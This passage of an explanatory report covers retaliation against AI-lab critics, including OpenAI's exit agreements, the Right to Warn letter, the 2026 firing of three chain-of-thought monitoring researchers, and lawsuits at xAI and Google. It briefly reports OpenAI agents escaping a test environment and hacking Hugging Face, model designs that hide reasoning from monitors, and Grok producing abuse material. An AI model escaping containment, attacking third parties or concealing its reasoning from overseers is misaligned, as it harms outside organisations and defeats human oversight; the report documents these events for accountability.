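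The next day, OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement terms. In a memo that CNBC saw, it told them that it would not enforce those terms, and that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the terms from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered "a majority" of past employees. The exceptions were people whose agreements were mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Vox pointed out that OpenAI had still not promised to let every former employee sell shares; a spokesperson said only that they had historically been able to and that the company didn't expect this to change.

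### Retaliation, deterrence or careless drafting?

Most of this was not retaliation, since OpenAI gave similar exit agreements to departing employees whether they admired or distrusted the company, often before they had said anything in public. OpenAI also says it never cancelled vested equity, and Kokotajlo, the best-known person to refuse to sign, kept his.

Careless drafting could explain the threat. The non-disparagement promise existed by 2017, and the rule that staff must sign a release to keep their units came in 2019. Someone may have added the new rule to an old template without considering their combined effect. OpenAI's quick retreat fits this account, as does one representative's assurance to a departing worker that the company was "just doing things by the book".

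The company's later conduct is much harder to explain as carelessness. People at the company held departing staff to a seven-day deadline, reminded them what they could lose, and switched to a different threat when one of them found a lawyer. They evidently understood that they could use equity to get signatures. A confidentiality clause that covers the non-disparagement promise itself mainly serves to stop others from finding out about the promise.

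Deterrence therefore seems the best description, at least by the spring of 2024. The evidence doesn't show who at OpenAI wanted it, or whether they meant to suppress safety concerns. A company might use the same agreement to prevent gossip, lawsuits or bad press. The threat to keep one man out of tender offers comes closest to retaliation, since OpenAI made it after he refused to sign a contract, but it wasn't a response to him reporting a danger.

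It is also unclear how much criticism the agreements prevented. The former employee at METR could not recall the financial penalties affecting a decision, and had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. Wanting to be known for keeping promises mattered more. The same person thought that criticism of labs was restrained more by ordinary confidentiality agreements, a desire to look neutral, and a lab's informal power to collaborate less or make life harder for a critic's friends. Hilton suspected that some signers felt quite constrained while others had never noticed the clause. Both were speaking from experience, but people too frightened to talk would be unlikely to join a public discussion.

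### Why outsiders misread the silence

A hidden agreement can badly mislead outsiders. Suppose 100 people leave a lab and 30 of them have serious criticisms. If each of the 30 independently has a 10% chance of speaking publicly, the probability that all of them stay silent is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. An outsider who hears nothing and doesn't know about the agreement could reasonably conclude that far fewer than 30 had serious criticisms.

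Now suppose that a secret agreement reduces each critic's chance of speaking to 1%. The chance that all 30 stay silent is then about 74%, so their silence is very weak evidence that the lab has treated its staff well. But the outsider doesn't know about the agreement, so she will still use the 4% figure and conclude that it has.

The secrecy was vulnerable because OpenAI had to show people the agreement before they signed it, and anyone who refused to sign had made no promise to hide it. High stakes and short deadlines made refusals rare, but the agreement could stay secret only if almost everyone who saw it signed or kept quiet, year after year.

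Scholl and his co-authors asked former OpenAI employees who were free to criticise the company to announce it, so that a colleague who said nothing would stand out. They borrowed the idea from the warrant canary, a notice on a company's website saying that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If such a demand arrives, the company removes the notice, and attentive readers can guess why. Scholl and his co-authors were especially worried about former employees who had moved into AI policy or safety testing, some of them in senior posts at the US and British government AI safety institutes. Hilton replied that people in such jobs usually have their own reasons not to disparage companies.

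At the time of the post, only seven people had publicly reported being free of the terms, and five of them said OpenAI had released them. The post expressed a suspicion that the company had not contacted everyone. But Piper commented that the half-dozen or so former employees she had spoken to beforehand had all since told her that OpenAI had released them, as had many others. She knew of nobody who had signed since 2019 and not been released, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email but could get a release by asking.

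One former employee said they had asked OpenAI for permission before saying anything, because the company's release email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement. Others who stayed quiet after being released probably just wanted to avoid a controversy. People who had mistaken silence for contentment now tended to take it as proof of a gag, which was probably also a mistake in most cases.

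An outsider learns more by asking former employees directly whether any agreement stops them from criticising the company. A "no" is informative, and a refusal to answer is less so. The company can also publish its standard exit papers or state in writing that no former employee has to keep their terms secret. None of this would reveal the informal pressures that the METR employee described.

### The Right to Warn letter

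On 4 June 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had links to Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, helped organise it, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge.

The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- They should not enforce agreements that prohibit criticism.
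- They should create an anonymous process for reporting concerns.
- They should support a culture of open criticism.
- They should not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first. The fourth was the most ambitious, because confidentiality agreements also protect legitimate secrets, and OpenAI had kept those agreements in force when it released former staff from other obligations.

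Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accusations thin. In the accompanying coverage, Kokotajlo's one specific complaint concerned Microsoft, which some staff thought had added a new version of GPT-4 to Bing without testing it properly. Microsoft denied this. Platformer also acknowledged the signers' explanation that their agreements stopped them from saying more. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the signers had nothing serious to report or were forbidden to report it, because the letter would look much the same either way.

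OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to an anonymous hotline, which AIWI says had been running since April, and to a new safety committee. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

Who signed by name is some evidence of who felt safe doing so. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two former OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign openly.

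### Regulators, senators and Anthropic

In July, The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets and prohibits companies from impeding reports to it. They alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could have led to penalties for workers who took concerns to federal regulators. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, a letter to the SEC's chair dated 1 July was written on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, so the number of complainants is unknown.

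AIWI found no public record of SEC action on the complaint. The agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have opened and closed one, or never taken up the complaint. The allegation that the agreements were illegal remains unproven.

Five senators also wrote to Altman on 22 July, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would remove any terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns, and asked whether it would keep its promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote on 1 August that he feared the agreements were stifling protected disclosures to regulators. He asked how many employees had requested permission to share information with federal authorities, which would have shown whether staff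 thought they needed permission. Grassley later introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns.

Anthropic had a similar problem. In July 2024, a forum user claimed, citing private information, that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, responded that Anthropic had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so and that the company would not enforce them.

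Anthropic's terms were considerably milder than OpenAI's, as there is no public evidence that it threatened equity people had already earned. It started removing the terms two weeks after Piper's first article and before the July discussion. But most outsiders probably heard of them only after Anthropic had begun to drop them. Even when OpenAI's agreement was widely reported, outsiders had no easy way to check whether a competitor used something similar.

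### What became of the signers

The careers of the named signers show little sign of blacklisting. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, and Hilton leads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group. William Saunders testified to the US Senate in September 2024 and now works at Anthropic, as does Ziegler. Carroll Wainwright, who left OpenAI around the time of the letter, soon joined an organisation he has not named. Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, leads an open-source project that checks the correctness of financial software. Kumar had left Google when he signed, and the other five had left OpenAI or were leaving it, so none was risking a job at the company he criticised.

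Nanda was working at Google DeepMind when he signed, and he still works there, so signing evidently didn't end his career at the company. But he is a prominent researcher whom Google would struggle to replace. He runs DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, and *MIT Technology Review* has put him on its list of innovators under 35. Most of the controversy also concerned OpenAI. The four people who worked at OpenAI when they signed would make a better test of whether signing led to retaliation, but they withheld their names, so outsiders cannot find out what happened to them.

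## Did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in 2026 for speaking up?

The public evidence doesn't settle this question. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had voiced their worries about AI under their own names while working there. OpenAI says the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information, but they say this was a pretext. By December, no court or regulator had publicly ruled on either account, and OpenAI still held most of the evidence that could show which is true.

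### What the three were working on

All three had worked on whether people can follow an AI model's thinking. In late 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is one way to catch a misbehaving model. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging developers to preserve people's ability to monitor models this way, and Wang was a co-author, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

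By the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised the two of them to talk about it.

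Balesni and Korbak also helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. METR's 26 August report on how the agents behaved alarmed many people in the industry, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic a few days later.

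OpenAI had let METR and Redwood examine internal records for that report, and Korbak was their main technical contact at the company. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak says he complained internally that METR would not get enough access. METR took on Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

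All three had been open about their opinions. Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of their earlier posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Balesni put the chance that AI will kill all humans above 10%. Wang, whom the three credited in their own letter with coining the term "pacing", warned about the rush towards self-improving AI. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so.

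### From a leak inquiry to three dismissals

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. The three researchers had been warning about something similar. Pachocki called the report "confused", but also said he worried about an industry race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak.

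OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three in separate 2 p.m. meetings. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

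OpenAI at first declined to name the people it had fired, saying only that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three published a letter and their own accounts of what happened on X on 8 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded the next morning, saying a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies.

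### What each side says

By their own accounts, the three heard different reasons, and OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled.

| | Reason they say OpenAI gave them | Their answer | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are normal security practice | Signal wasn't an approved channel, but using it wasn't the only reason |
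| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt | The same as for Korbak |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately | The company had no problem with the access itself |

OpenAI also told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company as having found a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI has not said publicly what the other violations were.

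Wang's case is the easiest to compare. She had once needed access to the executive's inbox for her work, and says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year before her dismissal. It didn't, and in September she opened an email meant for the executive. One such mistake, promptly reported, would be a strange reason to fire anyone, though opening dozens of emails would be a good reason. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself. It may have objected to what she did with the access, or it may no longer rely on the reason she remembers hearing.

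The other two cases largely concern what Korbak and Balesni told Greenblatt. His position was unusual because he was chief scientist at one outside group and a contractor for another, and he had publicly called for the investigation. Korbak could have had permission to talk to him about the agents' logs but not about Astra's design, and Balesni's permission to discuss a proposal could have been similarly limited. OpenAI evidently suspected one or both of sharing more than they were permitted to, but it hasn't said publicly what they told him.

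The disappearing messages make this very hard to resolve. OpenAI can't check the deleted texts, and the researchers can't use them to show that they kept the company's secrets. Security-conscious people routinely use this setting, so its use is weak evidence of what the researchers wrote, though a company investigating a leak has good reason to be annoyed by it.

All three deny leaking to The Information, as does Greenblatt. The article drew attention to a danger they had campaigned against, which gave them a possible motive, but other OpenAI employees who shared their worries had the same motive. Many people could also have known the details. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, which cites five people familiar with the company's practices, reports that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI does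 not appear to have publicly named the source.

### The open letter and the internal memo

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and top executives, and asked the company to:

- keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside it;
- preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models;
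- keep supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders, and set clear rules for it.

An unnamed research leader had responded in a memo to staff on 7 October, the day before the letter became public. The leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Wang replied on X that she would see how that turned out. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have endorsed such modest requests whether or not it meant to act on them, so the memo is weak evidence about the motive for the dismissals.

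One passage in the letter slightly weakens the researchers' case. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that until the week of the dismissals they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that this was part of what made OpenAI special. If the company had tolerated their dissent for months, something must have changed by late September. The leak is the obvious explanation, but the three fear that OpenAI's attitude to dissent changed after outside investigators embarrassed the company that summer.

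### Leopold Aschenbrenner and earlier departures

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which relied on The Information. Aschenbrenner was on the team that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led, and Izmailov had also worked on it.

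Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises his fuller account, which starts with a memo he wrote about how poorly OpenAI protected its model weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. He sent the memo to the board after a major security incident, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. Before dismissing him, OpenAI questioned him about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to the company, and what he had done during the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

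If the warning happened as he describes, it was a punishment for raising a concern, weeks or months before any dispute about a leak reached the public. Nothing the three researchers have published in 2026 links a penalty to a specific concern so directly. But Aschenbrenner's account also suggests another motive. He was an ally of Sutskever, who had reportedly played a key role in the attempt to remove Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* adds that Aschenbrenner apparently didn't sign the letter in which 95% of staff demanded Altman's return. OpenAI may have distrusted him for his part in that fight as well as for his memo, or it may simply have thought he had leaked.

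In both episodes, OpenAI investigated a leak, the accused had been in touch with outside researchers, and the two sides disagreed about whether anything secret had been shared. These similarities make a pattern of retaliation somewhat more likely, but one would also expect them at a company with many secrets whose safety staff talk to outsiders more than its other employees do.

Mowshowitz suspects that the Aschenbrenner case explains why OpenAI said so little in 2026. Aschenbrenner says the company told him explicitly which action he was fired for, and this made OpenAI look worse.

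Wang wrote that she and her colleagues "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances", but she named nobody in her post. Transformer counted eight people known for their AI safety concerns who had recently left by May 2024. It described only Aschenbrenner and Izmailov as fired, and Silicon does not connect Izmailov's dismissal to any objection he had raised. Leike resigned after a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over priorities and complained that his team had struggled to get computing power. His account may show how OpenAI treated safety work, but it isn't evidence that the company punished him for complaining.

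### Which facts would expose a pretext?

The researchers may have seriously mishandled secrets, OpenAI may have used small breaches as an excuse to get rid of critics, or overstretched investigators may have made a mistake. Balesni has said that part of him wishes it were "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". These explanations can overlap. A manager might have fired a critic for a real breach that she would have forgiven in another employee. Under California's test for retaliation, the criticism need only have contributed to the decision, provided the law protected that criticism.

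The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. The security team questioned employees besides these three. If some of them had also messaged Greenblatt on Signal, but had criticised the company less and kept their jobs, retaliation would look much more likely. It would look less likely if OpenAI had previously fired engineers who had not spoken out for similar breaches. There is no public information on either point.

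All three were outspoken, but that alone is not strong evidence that they were dismissed for it, because employees who talk to outside safety groups are mostly safety researchers, many of whom are outspoken. Suppose that 20 employees had such contacts and 15 of them had publicly criticised the pace of AI development. If an inquiry picked three of the 20 at random, all three would be critics about 40% of the time. If it picked three from a large workforce in which one person in ten was a critic, the chance would be only 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's investigators seem to have focused on contacts with Greenblatt, so the first calculation is probably closer to the real situation.

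The timing is mostly public, and it fits both accounts. The inquiry began within weeks of The Information's article, which fits OpenAI's account. But METR's damaging report had appeared only six days before that article, so if OpenAI resented the report, it could have acted at about the same time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a comment in which Balesni says he was asking colleagues, in the week he left, why OpenAI was still haggling with auditors over access. Investigators had probably examined his phone by then, in which case that objection can't have started the case against him, though it could have affected the outcome.

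Seeing OpenAI's written rules would also help. The company calls its policies clear, while the three say they acted "within the working norms of the time". OpenAI could publish its policies on messaging apps and outside researchers, and the dates it adopted them, without revealing anything about the individuals. Its case would be much stronger if a rule against using Signal for work was already in place before the leak, and much weaker if the rule dates from late September.

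Access logs could nearly settle Wang's case. They would show how often she opened the executive's emails, and IT records should show whether she had asked for her access to be removed. Logs are less useful for Korbak and Balesni, because the messages are gone and many people could see the technical details.

OpenAI has ordinary reasons to keep all this private. Former employees might sue, and explaining exactly which secrets they mishandled could expose those secrets. It is harder to see why the company couldn't give the three a written explanation in confidence. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns and predicted that it wouldn't. But US employers often don't have to give reasons for a dismissal, and a cautious lawyer might advise against giving them even if they were good.

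OpenAI also had general reasons to worry about security. NDTV reports that in August a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. On 13 October, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom it accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Anthropic has promised METR staff access similar to an employee's, but it tells its own employees not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. A strict response to a suspected leak about Astra's design is therefore not suspicious in itself.

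The leak inquiry was probably genuine. It's much less clear whether the researchers' criticism affected whom OpenAI chose to fire, or whether a warning would have been enough. OpenAI's public case looks weakest against Wang, whose alleged offence has no obvious connection to outside evaluators or The Information's article.

### How others responded

Most people who commented early on sided with the researchers. On 1 October, a campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) said Altman was "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee, accused the company of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. None of these critics claimed to know what the inquiry had found.

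On 12 October, Fortune published *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and AIWI's Karl Koch. They pointed out that OpenAI had fired the three safety researchers two days after its president signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with outside evaluators. They also listed incidents with AI agents that OpenAI had been slow to disclose. This is a fair argument for not taking the company's word, but a record of late disclosure doesn't show why OpenAI fired the researchers.

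Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. Casar had been asking about the Hugging Face attack since August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). According to Constantin (2026), the lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The answer would help compare the three with other employees. The lawmakers called them "apparent whistleblowers" who had lost their jobs for sharing information, although the researchers deny sharing anything confidential.

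The same letter cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, OpenAI ignored a serious concern, and being ignored can stop people from speaking up even if nobody punishes them.

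The lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published any by December. Unlike a subpoena, a letter from individual members of Congress can't compel a company to reply. The three researchers do not appear to have filed a lawsuit or a public complaint.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general blames an "internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. The article doesn't mention the dismissals, but the case could still matter to the researchers if it forces OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the METR investigation.

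Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. On the day California sued, the company instead signed agreements that gave METR and three other outside assessors limited access. All three researchers objected that this access fell well short of what Altman had promised in September, and Mowshowitz agrees.

### Fear among the remaining staff

The three also say the dismissals have frightened their former colleagues. Korbak says he has heard from people at OpenAI who are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Both accounts are secondhand and come from people with a grievance, though frightened staff would be most likely to talk to former colleagues.

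This could be true even if OpenAI had excellent reasons. Suppose Korbak did send Greenblatt secret details about Astra. His colleagues, who haven't seen the evidence, know only that OpenAI fired the man whose job was to talk to METR, and that he blames how he talked to METR. They can't tell which message got him fired, so the safest choice is to send fewer. Wang says people inside the company are also hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three, which would add to the confusion.

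Even if OpenAI showed that the dismissals were fair, its staff might stay cautious unless it also told them what they were allowed to do. The company could give them clear rules on outside contacts without admitting fault. It agreed with the letter that asked for such rules but apparently hasn't published any.

Nobody has publicly measured how afraid OpenAI employees are to speak up. Soon after the dismissals, Mowshowitz noted that current employees had not commented on them, though some post freely about the company. They may have been afraid, or following legal advice, or unwilling to judge a case whose facts they didn't know. METR could learn more by comparing how openly staff speak during its new assessment with how openly they spoke during the summer's investigation. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

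## What do the disputes at xAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic show?

Less is publicly known about disputes at other AI companies than at OpenAI, and much of what is known has little to do with advanced AI. Only the xAI dispute involves an employee who says in court that the company fired him for complaining about the safety of its models. The concerns at Google and Meta ranged from research papers to sexual harassment. The best-known people to resign from Anthropic in protest haven't said that anyone punished them. No court or regulator appears to have found that any of these four companies retaliated against someone over AI safety.

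### One manager at xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as what he called a safer alternative to OpenAI. Devin Kim joined a year later as one of its first engineers and later led the tooling for post-training research, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable chatbot. On 9 June 2026, Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, quotes his claim that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

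Kim took these concerns to his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. According to the lawsuit, Musk expected xAI to carry out proper safety testing, but Ba flouted Musk's directives and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. In mid-September 2025, Kim was about to present his findings to the company's leaders when, he says, Ba called him into his office and dismissed him, saying they should go their separate ways.

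According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, the complaint also alleges that Ba told Kim "AI will kill us all anyway" and that he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor one. It accuses Ba of misrepresenting figures about the Grok Code 1 model to avoid an audit required by EU rules, and says that Musk eventually had to intervene. When xAI's chatbot, Grok, compared itself to Hitler, the company apologised publicly and blamed old code and manipulation by users. Kim worked on re-evaluating Grok's political bias after the incident, and says his push for stricter safeguards made him a target.

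Neither xAI nor SpaceX had responded to the lawsuit when the first reports appeared, and eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) noted that no court had tested the claims. No answer or ruling appears to have been made public since. Ba left xAI in February 2026 for a post at the University of Toronto, and no public evidence links his departure to Kim.

The lawsuit accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. It probably focuses on unlawful acts because the state's main whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, protects reports of illegality but not reports of danger. A court may have to decide whether warning that a company will probably break the law counts as disclosing a violation. The most specific breach alleged in the complaint may help Kim least, because it concerns EU rules and the statute covers only local,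 state and federal law. California's newer statute for AI developers probably came too late for him. The governor signed it late that September, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, and Ba had dismissed Kim earlier in the month.

Other parts of the case look easier. Kim complained to the man who dismissed him, so xAI can't plausibly deny that the decision-maker knew. The timing also helps Kim. If the dismissal had nothing to do with safety, it would have had about a one in 50 chance of falling in the week before one particular presentation. But by his own account Kim complained repeatedly, and his lawyers could pick whichever event came closest. If he raised safety once a month, a dismissal on a random date would come within a week of his latest complaint almost a quarter of the time. A dismissal just before the presentation is still more suspicious than one just after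 an ordinary complaint, because the presentation would have reached people other than Ba.

Grok's later record makes Kim's concern look reasonable. His lawsuit came months after a global uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others, as Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) points out. But he could have been right about Grok and still lost his job for another reason. He sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, and about a week after the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, named him its president. The listing gave SpaceX a reason to settle quickly, which may explain when he filed, but the timing is little help in judging whether his claims are true.

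The claim about Musk would give Ba a motive. If Ba was ignoring orders from the head of the company, a safety presentation to its leaders could have exposed him. The claim would also make it harder for xAI to argue that Kim was pursuing his own agenda, since he was asking for what Musk wanted. It doesn't excuse xAI, because employers are generally responsible when managers dismiss people on their behalf. So far, the only evidence for any of this is Kim's own account.

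If he is right, the case shows how one manager could create a climate of fear under an executive who wanted the opposite. A manager needs only the power to assign a team's work, judge its performance and dismiss people without asking anyone. The team may believe that the chief executive cares about safety and still keep quiet, because the manager writes their reviews. The executive can limit the damage by removing the manager. If the executive only corrects the manager's decision, staff have the same reason to be afraid, as happened when PPG left Lawson under the supervisor he had reported.

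However, a co-founder isn't an ordinary manager, and some of the trouble at xAI isn't clearly due to Ba. Five of the 16 anonymous cases AIWI collected concern the company. In one, more than 30 current and former annotation workers, who label training data, reported that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. AIWI says xAI's safety team had raised concerns about such material internally without result, and that the company had only two or three safety staff for most of 2025. This suggests that xAI neglected safety in several places, though none of it is retaliation.

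One could test whether Ba was the cause by comparing how often staff in his group and in other xAI groups raised concerns before and after he left in February 2026. If the number rose only in his group, he was probably the reason its staff had kept quiet. Outsiders don't have records of these concerns, though Kim's lawyers might obtain some if the case goes ahead.

### Three researchers at Google

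Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 they worked on a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to AIWI, Gebru's manager had approved the paper before executives blocked its publication. Google asked Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. She replied with conditions and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google couldn't meet them.

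Google said it had accepted Gebru's resignation, while Gebru said Google had fired her. The two sides mostly agree on what happened and disagree about what to call it. Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant research and fell short of the company's standard for publication. Google's reason for ending her employment at once favours Gebru. It cited an email in which she had complained to colleagues about how the company treated women and had handled her paper. Google objected that the email was inappropriate for a manager, but it was still giving something she had said as the reason for the timing.

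AIWI says the dispute at Google led to an open letter with 7,000 signatures, an inquiry from Congress and changes to how the company organised its AI ethics work. That so many people objected in public suggests fear didn't silence everyone, at least at first.

Mitchell openly criticised how Google had treated Gebru. The company locked her account in January 2021 and fired her a month later. Google said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly used a script to search her own messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Both accounts could be accurate, since someone gathering evidence about her employer can easily break its security rules. As with the dismissals at OpenAI, it would help to know how Google treated employees who had copied similar files for other reasons. Neither woman appears to have taken her case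 to court.

Satrajit Chatterjee was a senior engineering manager at Google whose job included evaluating a project that used AI to design computer chips, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). He challenged a paper in which Google claimed that AI could speed up chip design, and the company fired him in March 2022. Google said it had dismissed him for cause, and it stood by the paper.

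A scientific disagreement alone would have given him little protection. His *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) includes a claim under section 1102.5, the same statute Lawson used, and another for wrongful termination. "Verified" means the plaintiff swears to the contents, so he has more to lose from a false statement than someone making the same accusation in an interview.

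Google asked the court to throw out these claims, but Judge Frederick Chung refused in a tentative ruling in July 2023. The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023) reports that the judge thought Chatterjee had adequately supported one central claim, that Google fired him for refusing to take part in something illegal. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The ruling therefore shows that Chatterjee had a legally valid claim, but not that Google retaliated or that its paper was wrong. Public reporting doesn't make clear whether the case has ended, or how.

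Google lost three researchers in about 16 months after disputes over AI research. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, says that Google managers have repeatedly clashed with staff who raised ethical or scientific objections, and that the company often presents a dismissal as a security or academic matter. This suggests a pattern of retaliation, but Google employs thousands of researchers, and nobody has counted how many challenged its papers and kept their jobs. All three left before Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind in 2023, so their treatment is weak evidence about Google DeepMind today. Neel Nanda signed the Right to Warn letter under his own name while working there, and he stayed.

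The same institute lists a newer case under Google DeepMind. William Huesman, a former director at Google Cloud, resigned in February 2024 and sued in November 2025. He says that a supervisor undermined and blacklisted him after he reported the man's misconduct, including drunkenness at work. Google had not responded to a request for comment. If his claim is true, this was retaliation, but by a manager outside DeepMind and over a concern unrelated to AI research. A count of retaliation claims at a company the size of Google will include many like this, and they are weak evidence about whether a model tester can safely speak up.

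### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

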